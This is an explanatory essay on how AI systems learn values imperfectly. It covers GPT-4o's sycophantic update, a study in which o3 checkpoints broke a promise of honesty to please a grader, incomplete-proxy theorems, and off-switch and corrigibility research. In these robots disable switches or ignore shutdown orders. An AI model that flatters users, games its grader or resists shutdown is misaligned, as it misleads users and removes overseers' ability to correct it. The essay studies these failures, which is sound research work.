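In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

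The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also says that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

If the main signal and users' ratings nearly balance, a small change in their weights can turn a model that usually corrects users into one that usually agrees with them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal is 0.1 higher for correction and users' ratings are 0.4 higher for agreement. If the ratings have a weight of 10 per cent, the combined reward is 0.05 higher for correction. At 30 per cent, it is 0.05 higher for agreement. At a λ of 30, a model that initially agreed half the time would agree 18 per cent of the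 time with the first weighting and 82 per cent with the second.

OpenAI didn't catch the problem in its tests before the release. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users who tried the new version in a small trial seemed to like it. Such a trial is a poor check on sycophancy, because the users who judge the model may share the bias that shaped its reward. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and released the model based on the users' reactions.

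The episode shows that a preference for agreement can matter in a deployed product, but it doesn't confirm the theory in detail. OpenAI changed several things at once and published no measurements of how much each contributed. It also changed the reward itself, while the formulas describe what happens when a developer optimizes a fixed reward harder.

### Models that aim at the grader's approval

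AI judges increasingly replace human raters, and they can have the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had a language model write grading instructions for each. Some told the judge to reward answers that validate the user's views. The researchers used each set of instructions to train a small model, and trained another with instructions that favoured the opposite value. After 10 training steps, the models trained for the 20 values agreed inappropriately 0.3 percentage points more often than their counterparts. The gap grew to 1.1 points after 250 steps and 3.0 after 1,000. With randomly chosen values, the effect went in both directions.

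In these examples, training reinforces a particular habit that the grader happens to reward. A model could instead learn to work out what its grader wants and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like one that follows their intentions. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem describes the same difficulty in people, whose behaviour fits more than one account of what they want.

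The researchers distinguished between the two possibilities by changing what a model believed. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. They trained another copy on documents that reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking its promise to be honest with a supervisor.

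They applied this test to two stages of a training run for OpenAI's model o3 that included no safety training.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The later model depended far more on what it believed about the grader. Across 14 coding evaluations, models from later in the run also increasingly sided with the grader over users and developers on style, such as which quotation marks to use, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others.

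The study concerned automated graders and didn't measure sycophancy. But if a model of this kind believed that its raters liked agreement, it would presumably agree with users even on subjects where the training comparisons didn't favour agreement. Correcting the reward on the prompts where developers had found a bias would then not be enough, because the model could keep agreeing wherever it expected raters to prefer it. Højmark and colleagues warn that more varied training may not remove reward-seeking either, since a model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward earns full reward on the new tasks too.

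## A learner that mistakes something people value for a bias

Raters who favour agreement can lead a system to treat a bias as a value, and a learner can also make the opposite mistake. Someone might rest every Sunday, keep up an old ritual or stay with a struggling firm out of loyalty to its owner. A learner whose human model includes laziness, habit and fear of change can explain all of this as error and leave rest, ritual and loyalty out of the reward it infers. As with the employees who put off saving, observing more of the same behaviour won't correct the mistake.

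A value learner needs a model of human error to do better than people, but that model can also lead it to mistake something people value for a bias. Christiano (2015) points out in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* that a system with a perfectly accurate model of human behaviour can only imitate people. To do better, it has to discard the behaviour that its error model classes as mistaken. The "easy" problem is working out what a person wants given unlimited computing power and, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, complete knowledge of the person's behaviour. Christiano argues that even this problem is wide open. Simple error models have been good enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but he doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company.

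### A wrong weight and a missing term

Suppose a person has 10 hours a day to split between work and leisure, and the true value of a split is the average of the natural logarithms of the two amounts. The best split is five hours each. A learner that has the right formula but the wrong weights gives each activity a share of the time equal to its weight. The last column of the table shows how many hours, split evenly, would be as good for the person as the learner's choice.

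| Weight on leisure | Hours of leisure | Loss of true value | Equivalent hours, split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (correct) | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.45 | 4.5 | 0.005 | 9.95 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.14 | 8.7 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 0.51 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.61 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | unlimited | 0 |

Weights of 0.55 and 0.45 cause almost no loss because, near the best split, an extra hour is worth about the same in either use. For small errors, halving the error in the weight cuts the loss to a quarter. But the size of the error is a poor guide to the damage, because changing a weight from 0.01 to 0 is a smaller change than 0.50 to 0.45, yet it turns a limited loss into an unlimited one. The loss here equals the KL divergence between the true weights and the inferred ones, which is infinite when the learner gives no weight to something that matters. The 2e guarantee doesn't limit the loss either, since the error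 in the inferred reward is itself unlimited where leisure is zero.

A small error about a person's biases can produce either kind of mistake. If the learner wrongly attributes half an hour of this person's five hours of leisure to laziness, it infers a weight of 0.45 for leisure and does hardly any harm. Suppose another person has true weights of 0.95 for work and 0.05 for a daily ritual, and spends half an hour on the ritual. If the learner wrongly attributes that half hour to habit, it gives the ritual no weight at all and the loss is unlimited. If it attributes only 24 minutes to habit, the weight is 0.01 and the loss is 0.04. Small errors most endanger values that people give little time to but would hate to lose entirely.

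A learner can include every value and still fail if it gets the shape of the reward wrong. Suppose it gives leisure a weight of 0.45 but treats each hour of an activity as worth the same as the last. It then maximizes 0.55 times the hours of work plus 0.45 times the hours of leisure, and allots all ten hours to work. A slightly wrong weight was harmless in the table only because the learner's reward there gave each extra hour less value than the one before.

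The unlimited loss also depends on assuming that having no leisure is infinitely bad for the person. If we add one to each amount before taking logarithms, the loss from omitting leisure is only 0.59. If work and leisure are perfect substitutes, so that only the total number of hours matters, there is no loss.

### When an incomplete objective becomes harmful

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) generalize the problem to any number of values. Their world has L attributes, and the person always prefers more of each. The attributes share resources, so once these are fully used, increasing one attribute means reducing another. Each attribute has a lowest possible level. The designer gives a robot a proxy reward that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot changes the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

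Their example is a system that recommends content online. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality.

In an example with invented starting values, revenue and quality begin at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts attention towards the proxy, the total rises to 20, when all four amounts are 5. It then falls back to 16 when revenue and quality reach 7, and ends at 14.1 when diversity and well-being reach zero. The harm stops there because attention use depends on the square of each amount, so pushing diversity below zero would use up attention instead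 of freeing it.

The main theorem gives the conditions under which optimizing an incomplete proxy causes unlimited harm. For any level of true value, the achievable states at or above that level must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or bad. When this condition holds, fully optimizing any incomplete proxy leaves true value at or below any given level, however low, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition is also necessary, because without it the result would fail for some incomplete proxy.

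The proof starts with the set of all achievable states whose true value is at least some level u. Because this set is closed and bounded, one of its states has the highest proxy reward. From that state, the robot can still lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes. This increases the proxy reward further, so fully optimizing the proxy must lead to a state whose true value is below u.

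Whether optimization helps at first depends on the starting point, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will. A person who spends two hours on work and eight on leisure is better off at first with a system that values only work. True value rises until the person works five hours, returns to its original level at eight hours, and then falls without limit. A person who starts with the best split is worse off immediately, though a small shift does little damage. Moving one hour from leisure to work lowers true value by 0.02.

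This theorem depends largely on competition for resources. If rest makes people more productive, a system that values only their output will still let them rest, though only as much as their output requires. The theorem also assumes that an omitted attribute can fall to a disastrous level and that the robot optimizes a fixed proxy completely. In the reviews published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2020), one reviewer summarized the theorem as roughly the claim that an optimal agent does arbitrarily badly if some region of the space is arbitrarily bad. Finally, the proxy must omit something altogether, so the theorem does not apply to a proxy that gives every attribute a slightly wrong weight.

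### Limiting impact and updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to make the robot keep every attribute the proxy omits at its current level. If the proxy correctly values the attributes it includes, every gain in proxy reward is then an equal gain in true value. For someone who works two hours, rests for five and wastes three, the robot can turn the wasted hours into work without reducing leisure. But it can't help someone who works two hours and rests for eight, even though that person would benefit from working more.

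Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is difficult for the robot to avoid affecting a large set of attributes that nobody has listed. A value that the learner has mistaken for a bias is even harder to protect, because reducing it looks like an improvement. To protect it, the designer would also have to forbid changes to supposed biases, and the system could then no longer help the employees who really do put off saving.

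The other remedy is for the person to revise the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because a robot could destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before anyone reacted. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which reduces an omitted attribute only to increase one that the proxy includes. The person then chooses the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, the extra true value per unit of resources, for the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small enough steps with such a proxy always help.

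The person who works two hours and rests for eight should name work in the proxy, because another hour of work is worth about four times as much as another hour of leisure. The robot should stop at five hours of each, when another hour of either is equally valuable. If the person revises the proxy only when they are already working nine hours, they are worse off than at the start. The guarantee therefore requires the robot to change the world slowly compared with how quickly people respond, and not to interfere with their ability to revise the proxy. Combining both remedies does better in theory, because the process converges to the best achievable state if the proxy always names the most and the least sensitive attributes and the robot holds the rest fixed.

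Revising the proxy makes the problem easier because people only have to notice what they now lack, rather than list every value in advance. But if a learner treats leisure as laziness, it may count a request for more leisure as further evidence of laziness.

### Is value fragile?

The broader dispute is about whether a future optimized for slightly wrong values would be nearly worthless. In the essay *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that it could be, even if only one component of human values were missing. A mind with all our values except a dislike of repetition might replay one excellent experience forever. A mind that valued the feeling of discovery or friendship, but not real discoveries or friends, would produce only the feelings. Yudkowsky claims that more than one such omission would be this destructive, but not that every omission would.

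Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that these examples remove a component of human values entirely, so they are little evidence about smaller errors. A face without a nose doesn't look like a face, but systems trained on photographs of faces rarely leave out the nose. A child drawing a face from memory might forget it, and Grace suggests that a person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom in the same way. A system that learned from plenty of data might make only small errors, such as valuing satisfaction slightly too much relative to joy. Grace makes an exception for a system that only pretends to share the goals it was trained on, since its real values could be almost anything.

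The work and leisure example supports both Grace's point that slightly wrong weights can be almost harmless, even under full optimization, and Yudkowsky's point that one missing term can ruin the outcome. Grace and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about which error a learner is likely to make.

The face analogy is weaker for value learners than for systems that imitate people. Photographs of faces show noses, and people's behaviour shows that they rest, but Christiano's argument implies that behaviour doesn't show whether rest is a value or a weakness. A face generator also produces typical faces, whereas a strong optimizer looks for the highest score. Marklund and colleagues similarly distinguish objectives that score actions, as imitation does, from the riskier kind that score only outcomes. Grace could best reply that a learner can also use what people say, and people say a lot about why they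 value rest, ritual and loyalty. That makes a learner less likely to omit a familiar value completely, though a designer still has to decide when to believe what people say over what they do.

Grace also argues that people's values would probably still differ somewhat after reflection, so an AI whose values fell within the human range might be no worse than another person in charge. That is reassuring if people differ only in how much weight they give the same things. Two people with weights of 0.50 and 0.45 on leisure would lose very little by living under each other's choices, but a person who cares about a ritual could lose everything under someone who sees no point in it. *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* (Grace, Young and Hart, 2024) makes the opposing case that moral views which agree about charity and theft diverge when taken to extremes. In its example, religious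 morality at its extreme has everyone singing praises in giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

The more recent *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) supports the view that value is easily lost. It suggests that the value of the future may be a product of factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, on a scale where extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1. Six factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is only 0.02. With five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average future is worth about 0.03.

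A product ranks outcomes in the same order as an average of logarithms, so this is the work and leisure example on another scale. On this scale, a missing factor removes all the value, but the loss is finite. Small errors can also add up. With two equally important goods, weighting one 10 per cent too high and the other 10 per cent too low reduces the product by 1 per cent. With a hundred such goods, half weighted 10 per cent too high and half 10 per cent too low, the product falls by about 40 per cent.

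This large loss is relative to the best feasible future, so people could still be far better off than they are today. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* raises the opposite concern, that factors between 0 and 1 leave out futures of negative value, which it describes as easy to imagine.

Marklund and colleagues' theorem on how much information a safe proxy must contain is a formal version of Yudkowsky's claim. That amount is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the designer must list so that at least one turns out to be achievable. For their coding agent, they suggest terabytes per outcome and perhaps millions or billions of outcomes. But Grace's argument depends on the kind of generalization that lets a system draw faces it has never seen, which the theorem largely assumes away.

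A learner can partly protect itself by staying unsure whether a habit is a bias. Suppose it gives a 10 per cent chance that leisure matters as much as work and a 90 per cent chance that it doesn't matter at all. If the learner maximizes the expected average of logarithms, it leaves the person half an hour of leisure. If leisure does matter, the loss is then 0.83 instead of unlimited. But this protection depends on the learner treating a day without leisure as infinitely bad. If it instead measures value by the hours of work when leisure doesn't matter, and by the square root of work times leisure when it does, it leaves the person only about two minutes with the same probabilities.

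## A robot that defers to a person whose reliability it misjudges

A learner that is unsure what people value can let them correct it before it optimizes too far. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that a robot can have a reason to allow this even if nobody has programmed it to obey. In the game, the robot's goal is to get the best result for a person, but it is uncertain what an action is worth to that person, who does know. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

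Suppose a robot's action is worth 1 with probability 0.7 and −2 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 on average. A rational person allows the action only if it is good, so deferring is worth 0.7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. The robot benefits because the person's decision depends on what the action is worth. If lightning might trip the off switch at random, the robot would do better to disable it.

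### People who sometimes judge wrongly

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, model such cases with a person who decides correctly with probability p. In the example, deferring is then worth

0.7·p − 0.3·2·(1 − p) = 1.3p − 0.6,

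which is better than acting if p is above about 0.54. A robot that puts p at 0.5 when it is really 0.9 acts at once and forgoes 0.47.

An error about the person's values makes this worse. If it raises the robot's confidence that the action is good to 0.95, deferring is worthwhile only when p is above about 0.90. The table shows what different robots do when the true probability that the action is good is 0.7 and the person is right 90 per cent of the time.

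| Robot's confidence in the action | Robot's estimate of p | Choice | True average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (correct) | 0.90 (correct) | Defers | 0.57 |
| 0.70 (correct) | 0.75 | Defers | 0.57 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 (correct) | Defers | 0.57 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | Acts | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 (correct) | Acts | 0.10 |

In the fourth row, two errors that are harmless separately cause a loss together.

If the robot is right about the action, it loses little from a small error in p. The loss is at most 1.3 times the error, where 1.3 is the average size of the gain or loss at stake. A small error in the probability of a rare disaster can do much more harm. Suppose an action is usually worth 1 but has a 1 per cent chance of being worth −1,000, and the robot puts that chance at 0.01 per cent. Even if it correctly puts p at 0.9, it acts without deferring, which is worth −9 on average, while deferring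 would be worth −0.1. A fixed p is too pessimistic about the person here if people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, as noisy rationality assumes, but not if they can't see the danger.

The kind of mistake also matters, and Wängberg and colleagues let p differ between good and bad actions. In the original example, two people could each be right 76 per cent of the time but make different mistakes. One allows every good action but blocks only a fifth of the bad ones, so deferring to them is worth 0.22. The other blocks every bad action and about a third of the good ones, so deferring to them is worth 0.46.

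For a noisily rational person, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the advantage of deferring as

σ²·S − |μ|·C.

The robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. S is the average rate at which the person's probability of allowing the action rises with its value, and C is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. If μ and the person's β are both 1, deferring loses about 0.12 when σ is 1 and gains about 0.21 when σ is 2. More uncertainty thus favours deference, but the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Excess uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from.

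### How little it takes to stop deferring

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives an example in which a small error rate is enough to make acting without asking the better choice. An assistant could book a hotel for Alice, and it thinks the booking is equally likely to have any value between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, while asking Alice first is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right. If the answer is wrong more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, the assistant does better to book without asking. The answer could be wrong because Alice deceives herself or because the assistant mishears her.

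Neth distinguishes deferring from listening. If the assistant could hear Alice's answer and still choose for itself, listening would never make it worse off by its own estimate. But with an error rate of 2 per cent, it would book the hotel whatever she said. That is arguably the right choice if its initial beliefs are reasonable. Neth points out, though, that the game was supposed to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly. Once Alice can be wrong, the assistant's willingness to defer depends on its initial beliefs about her preferences, which are presumably just as hard to specify.

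The advantage of deferring also shrinks as the robot learns. Once it has learned all it can from other evidence, it may be too certain to have much reason to defer, even if its conclusions are wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, consult those sources and then decide. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* adds that the original result requires that getting human feedback not reduce the payoff. In the example above, a robot that is 95 per cent sure of the action gains only 0.1 by deferring to a perfectly rational person, so it won't ask if asking reduces the payoff by more than that.

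Even a perfectly rational person can judge badly if the robot knows something they don't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant with code for deleting files. The person knows whether their computer runs the old or the new operating system, and the assistant knows which system the code was written for.

| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
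|---|---|---|
| Old system | 3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits and all four cases are equally likely, the person's best policy is to allow the code only on the new system, for an average of 1. This policy is always right when the code is for the new system and always wrong when it is for the old one. The assistant should therefore run code for the old system without asking, which raises the average to 1.75. An overall estimate that the person is right half the time would not show this. Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the person more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less often.

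### Robots that interpret orders

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that receives an order at every step. The robot uses the orders to estimate how much the person cares about various features of the outcome, then takes the action that looks best for the person. If the person is imperfect but the robot's model is correct, the ideal robot does better than one that obeys blindly, but it has to disobey sometimes to do so. When the person makes more mistakes, the robot eventually has a larger advantage over blind obedience but takes longer to learn.

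The researchers then gave the robot wrong models. As in the earlier results, misjudging β makes no difference to a robot that picks the reward that best fits the orders. But it can change the behaviour of the ideal robot, which weighs the orders against its initial beliefs. The robot in the off-switch example is like the ideal robot, since it weighs the person's judgement against its own 70 per cent confidence.

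Missing features do more harm than extra ones. In simulations with ten possible actions, a robot whose model lacked some of the features the person cared about obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. Such a robot treats an order as a mistake when it can't represent the reason for the order, much as a learner can mistake a value for a bias. A robot whose model had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it would have with the correct model, and still reached the maximum advantage over blind obedience. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

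They also propose a test for missing features. Suppose a robot knows only the time and cost of three routes, and one route is exactly midway between the others on both. No weights on time and cost can make that route the single best, so an order to take it suggests that something else matters to the person. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether a reward estimated from that order alone would have led it to obey. If the estimated rewards would have led it to disobey too often, it keeps obeying permanently. In the simulations, the test improved results when features were missing and did not worsen long-run results when none were.

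### When no order can change the robot's mind

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a modelling error can completely remove a robot's incentive to defer in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game. In its example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on a preference that only the person knows. In one case in ten, a programming error flips a sign, and the robot calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. The robot is still uncertain about the preference, but both values are above 1, so nothing it could learn about the preference would change its decision. It therefore takes the risky action whatever the person orders, and it ignores orders to shut down for the same reason.

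This causes a loss of 50 in one game in twenty, or 2.5 per game on average, when the most anyone can gain is 2. A sign error isn't small, but Carey says wrong initial beliefs or discount rates can cause similar problems.

One reply is to give the robot broader initial beliefs. Suppose the faulty robot allowed a 1 per cent chance that its sign was wrong, and assumed that the person gives a random order 1 per cent of the time. An order to take the safe action would then raise the probability that the risky one is worth −50 from 0.5 per cent to 50 per cent, and the robot would obey. If the robot allowed no chance of a sign error, that probability would stay at zero however often the person repeated the order. Carey objects that designers would have to include every error that could matter, and that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable.

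A single order can also be weak evidence, even from a perfectly rational person. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that, under a standard human model, a robot can't become certain of a goal by seeing an action that would also be among the best for another goal. Suppose an action is the single best choice for the true goal and one of two equally best choices for a rival goal. A robot that gave the true goal a 10 per cent chance would raise that to only 18 per cent after seeing the action.

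Carey also doubts that tests for misspecification are enough. Suppose a robot can't distinguish a good action from a bad one, and always performs the bad one. When the person orders the good action, the robot records that it predicted the order perfectly. It therefore passes Milli and colleagues' test, starts acting on its own, and keeps performing the bad action.

### Deference that does not depend on the human model

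Carey prefers a small shutdown module that engineers can verify and that works even if the rest of the system is wrong. In the example, the person orders the safe action and shuts the robot down if it disobeys, which yields 0.9 on average. This solution fails if the robot can avoid the situations in which the module works. Rewarding the robot for shutting down makes a correctly working robot shut down too. Making that reward exactly equal to what the robot expects from continuing is fragile, because even a tiny benefit from avoiding the switch would then lead the robot to avoid it.

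Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, instead gives the robot five separate goals and weights the four safety goals above the task. In order of priority, the safety goals are to wait for approval, keep the off switch working, tell the truth and avoid irreversible effects. The robot's estimate of the person's reliability affects only the task goal, so it waits even for someone it considers unreliable.

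Nayebi proves that neither a robot's deference to a person nor its benefit to them guarantees the other. In the off-switch example, a robot that always waits gets 0.57 if p is 0.9 but −0.21 if p is 0.3. The proof that people benefit assumes that they always switch the robot off when they expect its action to be worse than shutdown, so the person must still be reliable even if the robot no longer needs a correct model of them.

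The guarantees also hold when the robot learns the goals imperfectly. For a single decision, the probability of a violation grows at most in proportion to the error. However, the error must be small in every possible history, and high average accuracy doesn't ensure this. The theorem for many decisions is much narrower because it requires every safety margin to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and M is the sum of the four safety weights and the largest possible weighted task reward. The smallest margin is always less than M/4, so the theorem applies only if γ is below 1/9.

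The off-switch result assumes a robot that already aims at the person's good, whereas *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a method for making an agent with any goal accept updates. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) requires an agent to obey shutdown requests only in specified circumstances, which could exclude the case of the toddler in the car. But the designer who specifies those circumstances still has to judge when people are reliable.

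### Language models that decide when to ask

A system that decides whether to defer needs accurate estimates of its own reliability and the person's. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested how well eight language models estimate their own. The models predicted human decisions, such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and then either acted on the prediction or passed the case to a person. If a wrong action is four times as bad as passing the case on, a model should pass it on whenever its prediction has less than a 75 per cent chance of being right.

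The researchers told the models how accurate a simple prediction rule was in each type of case. They estimated that GPT-5-mini passed on half its cases when the accuracy was 53 per cent, and Llama 4 Maverick when it was 92 per cent. In 66 per cent of the combinations of model and type of case, models without this information behaved as though they overestimated their own accuracy.

Before training, one small model made the right choice 62 per cent of the time, and 79 per cent when the researchers stated the costs and let it reason at length. After they trained it to write out the cost calculation, it was almost always right, even on a type of task it hadn't trained on. But it relied on the accuracy figure in the prompt. Without one, it made up a figure and was right about 84 per cent of the time.

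DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju count the person's recorded decision as the correct answer, so in effect p is always 1. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) instead simulates a person who is right 80 per cent of the time. Its models diagnose why a robot has failed, either directly or after asking that person one question. The models still choose the diagnosis themselves after hearing the answer, which Neth calls listening rather than deferring. If a model's own diagnosis is more than 80 per cent reliable, it will do worse by trusting the answer completely than by ignoring it.
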